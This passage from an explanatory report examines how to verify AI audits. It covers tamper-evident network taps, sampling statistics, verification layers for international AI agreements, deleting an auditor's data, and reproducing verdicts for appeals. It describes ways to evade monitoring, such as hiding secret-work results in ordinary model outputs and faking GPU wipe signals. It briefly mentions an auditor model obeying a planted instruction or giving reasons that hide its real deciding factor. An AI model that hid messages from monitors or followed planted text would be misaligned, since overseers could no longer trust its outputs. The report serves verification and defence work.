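Even a complete log covers only the system that produced it. Rinberg says an audit has to establish both a positive commitment, which proves that a company is doing what it claims, and a negative commitment, or completeness statement, which proves that it is doing nothing else.

Suppose an AI company says it never trains on customers' personal data, and an automated check in an enclave scans its training data every week and reports finding none. The report is a positive commitment because it shows that the check ran on this data and what the result was. But the company could be training another model elsewhere on data the check never receives. Similarly, the hospital could connect the auditor to its current triage system while an older version still ranks patients on the night shift.

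Rinberg relies on a human auditor to make sure the AI auditor gets the real and complete records. She is the same visiting evaluator who looks for questions worth asking. Her broad access lets her connect the automated check to the real systems and confirm on each visit that it is still connected. Rinberg notes that METR already sends AI companies questionnaires and has placed a red-teamer (someone who looks for weaknesses by attacking a system) inside Anthropic. A person on site relies less on the honesty of whoever fills in the questionnaire. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could also do this job.

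Rinberg says that the agency gets its negative commitment because the auditor has access to the whole system. This is a bit optimistic, since an auditor with access to everything may not look at everything. The commitment also holds only for the day of the visit. A hospital that knew the auditor came every January could disconnect the check for the whole of July. If the auditor instead came on four random days a year, they would have about a 29 per cent chance of catching this in a given year, and an 82 per cent chance over five years.

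The auditor could send an invented patient through the live triage system and then look for that patient in the files that the check reads. A missing entry would show that the check and the hospital were using different data.

### Recording the evidence as it is made

The hospital could delete entries on Sunday because it didn't commit to its records until Monday, long after the events. If it had to commit to each record as the event happened, it would have much less opportunity to tamper with them. Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification* that the proposed neutral data centre for rival states relies on commitments of this kind.

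The most detailed plan is a working paper by Cankaya (2026), *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. His plan is for rival states that have agreed on rules for AI and want to check each other's data centres. It would work as follows:

1. The two sides put network taps on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside. A network tap is a device that copies whatever passes through a cable.
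2. The tap computes a hash for each batch of traffic and signs it. It uses fixed circuits instead of software, which leaves an attacker little to exploit, and it doesn't interpret the contents.
3. The signed hashes leave through an optical fibre that splits in two, so both sides receive the same ones. The data holder computes the hashes again from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap is sending out nothing else.
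4. The data holder keeps the traffic and writes an index to it. The index might state that one range of hashes covers a reply to a customer and the next range covers a file download.
5. Later, perhaps months later, the questioner picks some hashes at random. The data holder must feed the matching traffic into a sealed set of computers in its own building.
6. Those computers check the traffic against the hashes and rerun the declared AI computation to see whether it gives the same output. Other software, which may include a language model, then judges whether the computation broke a rule.
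7. The computers compare their results. If they agree, they release a minimal answer. When nothing is wrong, this may be just the list of hashes that they checked.

The questioner has held the hashes since the traffic crossed the cable, so the data holder risks a failed check if it later rewrites or deletes anything. If the data holder can't produce traffic that matches a chosen hash, it fails outright. If the rerun gives a different output, the two sides investigate, because the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault. They also investigate if the sealed computers disagree, and in that case nothing leaves the room.

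An error caused by a cosmic ray can look the same as an attempt to cheat, so Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for false alarms and agree beforehand on how to escalate. He leaves open what an investigation would involve, because that is partly a political question. A dishonest questioner could also cause faults on purpose, since each one can leak a bit of information. The two sides would therefore need to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

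Nobody has built the whole system, and Cankaya published the draft partly so that experts could point out its flaws. Work on the tap is further along. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap in which processors that are not mutually trusted check the same hashes.

In a much simpler scheme, a hospital's triage system could immediately send the regulator a numbered commitment to each decision it makes. The hospital then couldn't drop decision 312 without leaving a gap in the numbering. But the hospital's own software would compute the commitments, so a determined cheat could falsify a decision before committing to it. This is why Cankaya uses a tap that the data holder doesn't control.

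Even a tap can't detect a lie that someone types into the system, such as a nurse's false note about a patient's symptoms. It also can't record decisions made before it was installed. The regulator wants to know whether the system has *ever* demoted a patient because of HIV, and for those earlier years the regulator would still have to rely on whatever records the hospital kept.

### Which parts both sides must trust

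In Cankaya's plan, each side relies on its own devices and checks the other's, so they don't need a chip that both trust. He points out that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

| Part | Who has to trust it | What protects the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre splitters, one-way optical links and enclosures | Both sides | Both can inspect them, since they contain no computing parts |
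| Processors in the taps | The questioner | The data holder recomputes every hash |
| Sealed computers that examine the samples | Each side trusts its own, and a third party supplies another | Nothing leaves unless they agree |
| The AI servers under inspection | Only the data holder | The sealed computers rerun samples of the work |

A fibre splitter can be as simple as two glass strands fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Both sides must also trust the physical security around the equipment. Someone has to check that the taps are on the right cables, that no other cables leave the room, and that nobody replaces a device. Cankaya makes this security a condition of the plan, so the plan still depends on guards and inspectors, though they don't have to read any private data.

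The data holder might also try to get information past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks limiting such leaks to less than about a thousand bits per second is more realistic than stopping them completely. Another way to leak information is to hide the results of secret work inside ordinary replies. To limit this, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) proposes picking outputs at random and having the data holder show that a permitted computation would have predicted them. Better predictions leave less room for a hidden message. By the standard measure of information, an output word with predicted probability *p* can carry −log₂ *p* unexplained bits. That is 1 bit at a probability of one half, but only about 0.015 bits at 99 per cent, so a reply of 1,000 words predicted at 99 per cent could hide about 15 bits. This would give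 the questioner an upper limit on undeclared work, but not proof that there was none.

### How many records to open

If a fraction *p* of the records is false, a randomly chosen record is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random records are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the records are false and the questioner opens 300, the chance that all 300 are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. The questioner therefore catches at least one false record about 95 per cent of the time. The table applies the same calculation to the hospital.

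| Share of records falsified | False records among 200,000 | Random openings for about a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 20 | 30,000 |
| 0.0005% | 1 | 190,000 |

In the first three rows, the number of openings depends almost entirely on the share of false records, so three hundred openings would work about as well for 200 million patients as for 200,000. But sampling is little help in finding a single false record, because the regulator would have to open nearly every record.

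These figures assume that the regulator can detect a false record by opening it. It can if it has held a hash of the original since the day of the decision. But if the hospital submitted its hashes just before the audit, it could have rewritten records first, and the rewritten versions would match their hashes. The regulator could then open all 200,000 records without finding anything wrong.

An audit can deter cheating even when its chance of detection is much lower than 95 per cent. Cankaya assumes an opponent who will cheat only if it can stay hidden, and gives up when the chance of detection times the cost of exposure exceeds the gain. Suppose the hospital falsifies 200 records and the regulator opens 300, which gives a 26 per cent chance of detection. If exposure would cost the hospital €10 million, its expected loss is €2.6 million, which is more than the €1 million it would save by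 falsifying the records.

Cankaya also applies the formula to an imagined company with 200,000 AI chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. With 100 of those chips producing zero-knowledge proofs, the company could prove about 11,000 random requests a day. If none of the proofs failed, an auditor could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of that day's requests broke the rules, which could still be almost 5 million requests. Sampling is therefore well suited to finding a large secret project, which takes a great many computations, but not to finding a single conversation in which someone asked for help with a weapon.

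### Is recording at the source too intrusive?

The data holder keeps everything the recorders copy. This matters because a recorder on every cable copies all the data that passes, including material that no question will ever concern, and could otherwise be more intrusive than the audit it supports. The questioner receives only hashes, and in Cankaya's plan confidential data doesn't leave the building even in encrypted form. The sealed computers process only the random samples and release only the agreed result.

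This is a good answer to worries about what the questioner learns, but it's less convincing about two other risks. The questioner controls one of the sealed computers, which processes the other side's secrets. Cankaya says there is practically no tolerance for leaks from that room, because even a few bits could matter. The data holder must also keep records that it might otherwise have deleted, which gives thieves more to steal. This is a much bigger change for an AI company that promises customers not to store their conversations than for a hospital, which keeps its triage log anyway.

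As a compromise, Rinberg suggests that those companies store each conversation encrypted so that only the enclave, not the company, can decrypt it. The enclave would do so only to answer questions within the scope that the company and its customer signed. He admits that this is no longer zero retention, because the records exist and poor security could expose them. The company could also still delete a conversation, so the questioner would need a hash of it made when it took place.

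### Six ways to look for what is missing

Taps can't monitor a data centre that nobody knows about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the task in two. States must check that each other's declared uses of AI chips are as described, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. The paper, which RAND released before peer review, draws on the literature and 18 interviews with experts. It covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and proposes six largely independent layers of verification.

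| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | States may not trust the supplier, and may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Vetted devices compare the traffic between chips with the declared uses | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work adds up to the total | The analysis probably needs separate computers that both sides trust |
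| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and that a cheat would have to defeat all of them at once. They also expect people to be able to get around the three technical layers until research advances considerably. The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

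The hospital has similar versions of several of these layers. Backups may still hold the deleted entries, and a database administrator may remember who asked for the deletion. Rewriting 2,000 patient files would probably take several people, any of whom might tell someone. But one administrator with a password could delete 20 log entries without help, so whistleblowers and random sampling are both most likely to miss small deletions.

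## Can anyone verify that the auditor was deleted?

Once the auditor has read the real records, the hospital may fear that somebody has secretly kept a copy of the auditor. Searching afterwards can't settle this, because a copy could be anywhere. The best evidence comes from before the audit, when the hospital can check that the auditing program has no way to save what it reads or send it elsewhere.

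### Why forgetting is valuable

An operator can end a model's session but can't make a human inspector unlearn a diagnosis. This difference also matters when people sell information. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described a paradox in which a buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but once she has inspected it, she no longer needs to pay. The seller foresees this and shows her nothing, so a sale that would have helped both of them never happens.

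In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) ask what would change if people could take a pill that erased chosen memories, and others could see them take it. In one example, an American agent in Moscow offers to sell the KGB a list of other agents. The KGB pays through an intermediary and holds the agent while it checks the list. If its officers don't like the list, they take the pill, he returns the money, and they let him go. If they do like it, he keeps the money, and they can make him take the pill so that he can't sell the list again.

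Another of their games, which they credit to Wei Dai, shows how forgetting can benefit the person who forgets. A pharmacist sees the same customer on two days and can sell him one dose each day. The most the customer would pay is the same both days, but the pharmacist knows only that it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

A pharmacist with a normal memory charges 0.30 on the first day. If the customer buys, she concludes that he can afford more and charges 0.60 on the second day. Otherwise she leaves the price at 0.30. The customer foresees this, so he buys on the first day only if a dose is worth at least 0.60 to him. If it is worth 0.50, he does just as well by waiting. On average, 40 per cent of customers pay 0.90 over the two days, 30 per cent pay 0.30 and the rest pay nothing, so she earns

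0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45.

A pharmacist who takes the pill treats a returning customer as a stranger on the second day and charges 0.50 both times. Half of customers pay that twice, so she earns an average of 0.50 per customer over the two days.

She earns more because the customer knows she will forget, so he has no reason to hide what he would pay. If he didn't know, he would still hide it. Similarly, a regulator benefits from an auditor that forgets because the hospital will open more of its files, but only if the hospital has good reason to believe the auditor will forget.

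*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an enclave in place of the pill. An inventor and an investor each send an AI agent into it, and the inventor's agent reveals the invention. If the agents agree on a price, the enclave releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either agent walks away, the enclave deletes the session.

Suppose an invention is worth $1 million with the investor's help and $400,000 without it. Without protection, the inventor reveals nothing and keeps the $400,000. In the enclave, the agents split the extra $600,000 equally, so the inventor gets $700,000 and the investor $300,000.

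The model assumes that the enclave deletes what it should, but it allows for a dishonest enclave provider, who has more reason to steal a more valuable secret. Stephenson and colleagues would therefore split the secret among enclaves from several providers, so that several would have to collude to steal it. Their scheme protects a secret only up to a certain value, which rises with providers' chance of being caught and the penalties they face.

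Deletion is simpler in an audit than in a sale. The regulator never needs the records themselves, so the enclave can delete the session whatever the verdict is.

### What has to go

An auditing model is mostly a file of fixed weights, which don't change when the model reads the hospital's records. If the weights are public, thousands of other people may have the same file, and destroying one copy wouldn't protect anyone. "Deleting the auditor" therefore usually means deleting a session and anything that came out of it.

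| What might survive | What it could reveal | How to get rid of it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's context | The files it read and its notes on them | End the session and wipe the memory |
| Cached computation | Numbers the model derived from the files, to avoid processing them again | Wipe the memory of the processor and the graphics chip |
| Logs and crash reports | Parts of files, or whole prompts | Turn them off before the audit |
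| Backups and snapshots | Anything on the disk or in memory at the time | Don't make any, or encrypt them and destroy the key |
| Keys | Anything that someone recorded in encrypted form | Erase every copy |
| A memory store | Facts and summaries that the model saved for later sessions | Don't give the auditor one |
| Weights trained on the records | Traces of patients' data throughout the model | Destroy the trained weights |

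The last row applies only if someone trained the model on the hospital's notes, perhaps to teach it the nurses' abbreviations. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) cites draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, which warns that erasing a person's data from a model may require retraining or deleting the model. If the records must later be erased, the auditor should therefore not be trained on them.

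Rowstron's auditor keeps nothing after a session. But in the remote version, ending the session doesn't delete anything the outside AI company has logged, so the hospital would have to rely on its contract with that company.

Ending a request doesn't necessarily clear a computer's memory either. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), researchers put unique markers in prompts to a model that ran partly on a graphics chip. A snapshot of the computer's main memory, taken immediately after a request, contained nine of the markers. After two more requests, the memory contained all sixteen. Memory-cleaning software removed much of this residue, but not all.

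These tests used consumer software without an enclave. An enclave would encrypt the main memory, so an outsider who copied it couldn't read the prompts. But the prompts could still be in memory when the same program starts its next job, so an auditing program should shut down completely between audits of different hospitals.

### Why nobody can find an absence

The hospital could watch an inspector burn her notebook and still not know whether she had photographed it. Copying is even harder to detect on a computer because it leaves the original file unchanged, and the copy can be tiny. A list of which of the 200,000 patients have HIV needs one bit per patient, or 25 kilobytes, less than most photographs. Even a perfect search of the auditor's machine would not find a copy on a memory stick in someone's pocket.

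A deletion receipt has the same limitation. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents that sends a delete request to every registered database, queries each one to confirm that the item is gone, and then seals a receipt. The check can detect a failed deletion in a registered database, but not a copy in an unregistered one.

Engineers have therefore looked for ways to prevent copies, or to make them useless, so that nobody has to find them.

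### Code that cannot keep the records

The most practical method combines attestation with a program that has no way to save the records:

1. The developers publish a program that holds records only in working memory. It has no remote login and can send out only the agreed results.
2. The hospital reviews the code and checks the attestation.
3. The hospital encrypts its files so that only this program can read them, and sends them in.
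4. The program releases the verdict, erases its keys and shuts down.

If the only program that could read the files could not copy them, there is no copy to search for. Rowstron's auditor runs in a stripped-down software package without a shell (the program that lets a person type commands), so an intruder would have fewer tools for copying data.

This method assumes that the hardware is sound and that the reviewers found every way information could get out. Besides the auditing program, they have to check the operating system, which may write working memory to disk when memory runs short, and the model-serving software, which may log prompts by default.

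### Destroying the key

An audit with too many files to fit in working memory may have to store some on disk. The program can encrypt everything it stores and destroy the key at the end, which makes every stored copy unreadable, including backups the operators have forgotten. This is much easier than finding and overwriting each copy.

The hospital could keep the key on its own server and destroy it there without relying on anyone's receipt. But the auditing program also needed the key to read the files, so the hospital must still trust that the program erased its copy and saved nothing unencrypted. The encryption also has to stay unbroken for as long as the records are sensitive, which could be sixty years for a young patient's diagnosis.

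### Power and wiping

Ordinary working memory loses its contents soon after it loses power. In January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues wrote that enclaves on NVIDIA's H100 and H200 graphics chips had no mechanism to guarantee that they retained nothing between uses, and that, unlike main processors, the chips didn't keep data confidential within their own memory. Operators would therefore need to isolate the chips and switch them off and on between uses, which is expensive.

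The earlier point about statelessness looks too strong, because operators can clear an H100 without cutting the power. According to ACM Queue in 2023, switching the chip into or out of confidential mode requires a reset that wipes its memory and clears its registers before the next customer gets it. NVIDIA's operations guide adds that once the keys for a confidential session are gone, the chip can't start another session without a reset that wipes it.

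But the wipe happens when the chip resets, and the chip doesn't reset after every question or even every job. The guide recommends persistence mode, a setting that stops the driver from destroying the session's keys whenever the chip is idle. That makes sense for a busy commercial service, but an audit should end with a deliberate reset, and probably begin with one too.

According to *CloakLM* (2026), Hopper and Blackwell chips control which programs can read their memory but still hold the data there unencrypted, because encrypting it would slow the chips too much. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that the newer Vera Rubin system protects memory and register states. That protection would limit who can read the data during a session, but it doesn't establish that anything erases the data afterwards.

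Outsiders can't easily check the wipe. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) studied NVIDIA's H100 chip by intercepting its communications with the rest of the computer. They found that the wiping commands are signed, so a tampered command would fail. But the channel also carries unprotected status signals, and someone who controls the computer might in principle fake a signal that the wipe has finished. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA.

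They also had to rely on NVIDIA's patents for much of what they say about the wipe, since the software inside the chip is secret. Attestation can show the hospital that the chip is running NVIDIA's approved software, which is supposed to wipe the memory, but it doesn't prove that a particular wipe happened. The hospital has to trust NVIDIA that it did. A wipe also doesn't delete copies that left the chip earlier.

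### Filling the memory with random data

A proof of secure erasure requires less trust in the manufacturer. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed the idea in 2010 for small embedded devices. A simple version works like this:

1. The checker sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory.
2. The checker then sends a fresh random key and asks for a hash of the key and all the data.
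3. The device has to answer quickly. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that kept something else would be missing part of the data and couldn't compute the right hash.

The checker must know exactly how much memory the device has, and the device must have no outside help. Both assumptions are reasonable for a simple sensor but not for an AI server, which has disks, network cards and many small controllers with their own memory. If the checker overlooked 25 kilobytes in any of them, the list of patients with HIV could remain there.

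The proof also can't rule out a copy that left the machine earlier, so it would work best in a sealed room without outside connections, like the neutral data centre proposed for rival states. Guards would be responsible for stopping copies from leaving, and the proof would show that the machines were clean before anyone removed them.

### One-time programs and quantum deletion

A one-time program avoids the need for deletion by working only once. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum proposed the idea in 2008. In the hospital's case, it would work roughly like this:

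1. The hospital scrambles a circuit that contains its records and can answer a question about them. Each bit of the question has two keys, one for 0 and one for 1.
2. The hospital loads the keys onto small hardware devices and gives the regulator both the devices and the scrambled circuit.
3. The regulator enters a question. For each bit, a device releases the matching key and destroys the other.
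4. The regulator uses the released keys to run the circuit and get one answer.

The regulator can't ask a second question because the keys it would need no longer exist, and it never holds readable records. This depends on the devices destroying the unused keys. A scrambled circuit for a language model that reads thousands of files would also be enormous. Schlegel and Sun, who treat one-time programs as a formal version of the pill, note that practical ones run in enclaves. Such programs have the same weaknesses as any other program in an enclave.

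Quantum physics offers a stronger guarantee, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. In 2020 Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam showed how to encrypt a message in quantum particles so that the holder can later prove they deleted it. The holder can measure the particles in a way that preserves the message, or in another way that destroys it and produces a certificate. If the sender accepts the certificate, the holder can't recover the message even after getting the decryption key.

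Quantum certified deletion is the only method here that rules out copies everywhere without relying on a sealed machine. But it proves only that someone destroyed a message without having read it, and the auditor has to read the files to answer the question. Once read, their contents are ordinary data that anyone with access can copy. In 2022 Alexander Poremba showed that a quantum computer could, in principle, compute on an encrypted message and still prove afterwards that it had deleted the message. Running a language model this way would require quantum computers far beyond any that exist.

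### What happens when assistants try to forget

Several experiments in 2026 tested deletion in AI assistants that store information about users for use in later conversations. In June and July, Jarin and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. They invented two people, using a list of 83 kinds of personal information, and talked to each assistant as those people. Many of the details were unusual, so an assistant that repeated one had probably stored it. Across about 3,800 sessions, they tested what each assistant had stored, what it showed the user, and what it still revealed after they deleted everything.

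Jarin and colleagues found that full deletion greatly reduced the leaks, but all five assistants still revealed some information, including details about health and self-harm. The memory shown to users also left out about 20 per cent of what the assistants had stored, so a user who saw an empty list could wrongly conclude that everything was gone. A language model judged the replies, so the percentages may be slightly off.

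Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, show why deleting a message often doesn't delete the information in it. Suppose Alice tells her assistant her door code. The model writes a summary of the day that includes the code, then uses the summary to update her profile. If she deletes her message, the code is still in the summary and the profile. Mem0, an open-source memory system they examined, responded to a deletion by writing the old text into a history table.

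Researchers planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations, had a model write memories from those conversations, and then asked the system to forget the secrets. They assumed that an attacker later obtained every file and all the current keys.

| Method of deletion | Secrets recovered out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| A separate key for each item, destroyed on request | 67 |
| Linera, their own system | 0 |

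In Linera, the key for each memory depends on the keys for everything the model saw when it wrote that memory. Destroying the key to Alice's message therefore also makes the summary and the profile unreadable, even if nobody knows where the copies are.

The price is that Linera forgets a lot of harmless material. If a memory draws on *f* messages and the user deletes a fraction *p* of all messages at random, the memory survives with a probability of about

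(1 − *p*)^*f*.

If each memory draws on four messages, deleting 1 per cent of messages should destroy about 3.9 per cent of memories, and Ameur and colleagues measured 3.8 per cent. When the model wrote summaries of whole sessions, which could draw on more than a hundred messages, the same deletion destroyed 73 per cent.

A system can also delete part of what a model has computed while reading a conversation. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, modified a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to record which stored numbers came from which exchange. To forget an exchange, the system excludes its numbers and recalculates how much weight to give the others. In 32 checks, the result matched an independent recalculation almost exactly.

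But an attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never contained the exchange. Ramesh points out that numbers stored after the exchange may already reflect it. The modified model revealed fewer deleted answers than one that was only told to forget. The main tests used only eight short fictional records, and two were excluded from the later tests because the model couldn't recall them well enough.

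These results don't measure how much an auditor would leak if it had no memory store. The assistants save information on purpose and then have to find it all again, whereas an auditor built like Rowstron's never writes summaries for a later session. Linera's guarantee also doesn't cover the two main risks with such an auditor, which are data in working memory at the moment of deletion and copies someone took out earlier.

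The experiments are more relevant if the operators give the auditor a memory, for example so that it can use what it learns at one hospital to audit the next. Deleting the first hospital's files would then not remove what the auditor had learned from them. The safest design is to start each audit from the published weights on a freshly reset machine. Ramesh had to compare his edited memory with one that had never contained the exchange, but an auditor that starts this way doesn't need that comparison because it keeps nothing from earlier hospitals.

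The hospital can test this by putting an invented patient with an unusual detail in one session, then trying to get the detail out in another, as Jarin and colleagues did with the assistants. If the detail appears, the auditor isn't stateless. If it doesn't, the auditor may still have it, so the hospital also needs the evidence from the code and the hardware.

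## What can be checked or appealed after the auditor is gone?

An auditing model that keeps nothing is safest for the hospital's patients, but nobody can question it afterward. A regulator who doubts a human inspector can ask her which files she opened and why the weight for antiretroviral drugs didn't worry her. If a model answered "no" and its operators then wiped the session, the regulator can't ask how it reached that answer. The "no" and its valid signature look the same whether the model read everything carefully, missed the word "Biktarvy" or obeyed a planted instruction. Anyone who wants to check the verdict later has to use what the audit recorded or run the audit again.

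### A record of every request

In Agentic Witnessing, both sides keep a running hash of the auditor's requests and the hospital's replies. A simplified version shows why neither side can edit the record afterwards. Each side gets a new value by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding a number that stands for the latest request and reply, and keeping the last three digits. In this example, the hospital's list of files and the session's ticket give a starting value of 250.

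| Step | Request | Reply | Number | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the files | Three file names | 18 | 7 × 250 + 18 = 1,768, so 768 |
| 2 | Open the table of risk weights | The table, with a weight for antiretroviral drugs | 45 | 7 × 768 + 45 = 5,421, so 421 |
| 3 | Search the staff guidelines for "HIV" | No matches | 30 | 7 × 421 + 30 = 2,977, so 977 |

Suppose the hospital later claims that the table had no such weight, which would change the number in step 2 to 46. Step 2 would then give 422 and step 3 would give 984, but the hospital has signed 977. With this toy rule, the hospital could also change step 3 to get back to 977. Rowstron uses SHA-256, a standard hash function for which nobody knows a practical way to do that.

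For each question, the hospital and the auditor sign a certificate covering the final chain value, the verdict, the question and its number, and the token that authorised the audit. The certificate therefore ties the verdict to the exact evidence behind it without revealing that evidence.

The evidence is in the encrypted log, which contains every question, request and reply, and the model's reasons for each decision. The regulator gets a copy too, but can't read it without the hospital's private key. The hospital could hand over a decrypted log instead of the key, and the regulator could check the requests and replies against the chain. But the chain's formula doesn't include the model's reasons, so the auditor should also sign the whole log before encrypting it.

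The regulator has its own list of small questions and signed answers, which can reveal a contradiction like the one in the StreamBox audit. But it can't see how thoroughly the model searched the data. An early draft of Rowstron's paper described requiring a minimum number of steps to guard against a "lazy auditor". Reporting the number of requests behind each answer would leak extra information, just as response times do. Enforcing a minimum inside the enclave would be a better safeguard because it adds nothing to what the regulator sees.

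### Who can read the record and who has to sign it

The readable log belongs to the party under audit. This makes sense if the hospital is wrongly accused, and Rowstron intends the log partly as evidence that the hospital could use in court. But if the hospital cheated, a regulator who has seen only the word "no" may never become suspicious enough to seek the legal or contractual remedies that Rowstron describes. An independent reviewer, under a duty of confidence, could open a random sample of logs. The hospital would have to agree to this before the audit, because afterwards it would know whether it had something to hide.

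The hospital also signs after it learns the verdict, and Rowstron's protocol has no rule for what happens if the hospital refuses. He used a model checker, which explores a protocol's possible sequences of events, to show that the protocol eventually produces a certificate even if the data holder floods it with invalid messages. But this result depends on "weak fairness assumptions". In this kind of analysis, weak fairness means that a step that remains possible will eventually happen. If the assumption covers the hospital's signature, as it seems it must, the analysis assumes that the hospital won't refuse forever.

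The auditor could remove most of the temptation by first sending the hospital a commitment to the verdict, mixed with a random value so that the hospital couldn't find the verdict by trying all four possible answers. The auditor would reveal the verdict to both sides only after the hospital had signed the commitment and the final chain value. The hospital might still guess the verdict from the files the model opened and shut the auditor down, so the two sides also need a deadline, after which the auditor issues a certificate marked as unsigned by the hospital. The regulator could still rely on the auditor's own signature, which the attestation ties to the enclave.

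### Running the audit again

If the auditor was an open model, anyone can load the same weights again after the first copy is deleted. But a fresh copy given the same prompt and records may not reach the same verdict, because identical inputs often produce different outputs in practice.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer that keeps only three significant digits has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding the second 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips split long sums into pieces and may combine them in a different order each time. The resulting differences are tiny, but a model chooses each word by comparing scores, so they can change its choice when the top scores are close. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, observed this on an H100 chip. At the 280th step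 of a reply, one score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which made another word score highest, and the rest of the reply was different.

In a September 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab attributed most of the variation to how busy the server is. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The company rewrote the affected operations so that batch size no longer mattered. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the rewritten operations gave identical results in 1,000 runs of one model but slowed it down, and the team behind SGLang, a popular program for running models, later cut the slowdown to about 34 per cent.

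Reproducible modes do not yet always work. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested those of SGLang and its rival vLLM. With a Llama model, vLLM's mode passed every test. With Google's Gemma3-4B, both modes sometimes produced different scores when the batch changed, or when the software split the prompt differently or reused earlier work. Their own system matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also proved mathematically that its design produces matching results, although the proof relies on some components they did not verify.

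Reproducible output is easier to provide in an audit than in a busy public service, because an audit has no other users to slow down. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for reproducible output could cut the speed of a whole batch by 56 per cent. Running a request alone isn't always enough to make its output reproducible, since the changed score on the H100 came from a request that was run alone. Qi and colleagues fixed that by switching off one component.

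Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, records the conditions of a run instead of changing the software. He found that ordinary software gave identical results, down to the last bit, when he fixed the type of chip, the software versions, the number format, the way the work was divided among chips, and the batch size. The exceptions came from certain operations, used with some compressed models, that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. He also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA chips, and he tested it on a complete pass through a 4-billion-parameter model. Such a program could help a hospital that appeals in ten years, when the original type of chip may be hard to find.

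The prompt must also be the same, including any text that software adds automatically. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the standard template for a Llama model inserts today's date. In tests that ran past midnight, the date change alone altered the output for up to 37.6 per cent of prompts. Anyone repeating an audit a year later would therefore need to put the original date in the prompt.

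In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) call exact repetition infeasible and instead compare a model's scores statistically with those of an ideal calculation. They want to catch commercial services that secretly substitute cheaper models. In one example, the service cheats on a tenth of requests and the test recognises only 1 per cent of the bad replies, so an auditor needs about 3,000 requests for a 95 per cent chance of catching it. This works for a company that answers millions of requests, but it can't settle whether one hospital's "no" was genuine. *EigenAI* (2026) resolves disputes by rerunning the model and comparing outputs, so it requires every bit to match.

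An exact repeat of the hospital's audit seems achievable with an open model if the two sides plan for it. They would record the conditions and the random seed, and the hospital would keep a frozen copy of its files, since patient records change every day. The old list of hashes would show whether the copy was genuine. In the remote version of Agentic Witnessing, the weights belong to an outside company, which could change or retire the model and make an exact repeat impossible.

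An exact repeat would confirm that the agreed model gave this verdict on these records, but not that the verdict was right, because the repeat would reproduce any mistakes. To test whether the verdict was right, the regulator needs a different model, a differently worded question or a human reader.

### Whether the model's reasons explain its verdict

The log includes the model's written reasons for its decision, but the model generated that text too, and it may leave out the deciding factor. For example, the model might write that the drug weight serves only to prevent dangerous drug interactions, when a comment planted in the code influenced its decision. A reviewer can rely more on the list of files the model opened, because both sides signed it.

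The reviewer can also test the model's stated reasons by deleting the planted comment from the frozen files and running the audit again. If the verdict changes from "no" to "yes", the comment made the difference, whatever reasons the model gave. Exact repetition is most useful here, because without it the change might be due to rounding. One such test is still weak evidence about a borderline verdict, which almost any edit might flip, so the reviewer should also try some harmless deletions of about the same length.

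### Appealing against a "yes"

Rinberg's design for an auditor in an enclave includes an appeals process for a party that the model has wrongly flagged. He reasons that if the flag is wrong, some fact must exist that would show it, and the flagged party is the one most likely to have it. That party gets a fixed period to submit one of two things to the enclave:

- a minimal correction to the data, such as fixing a typing error that set off the flag, after which the audit runs again
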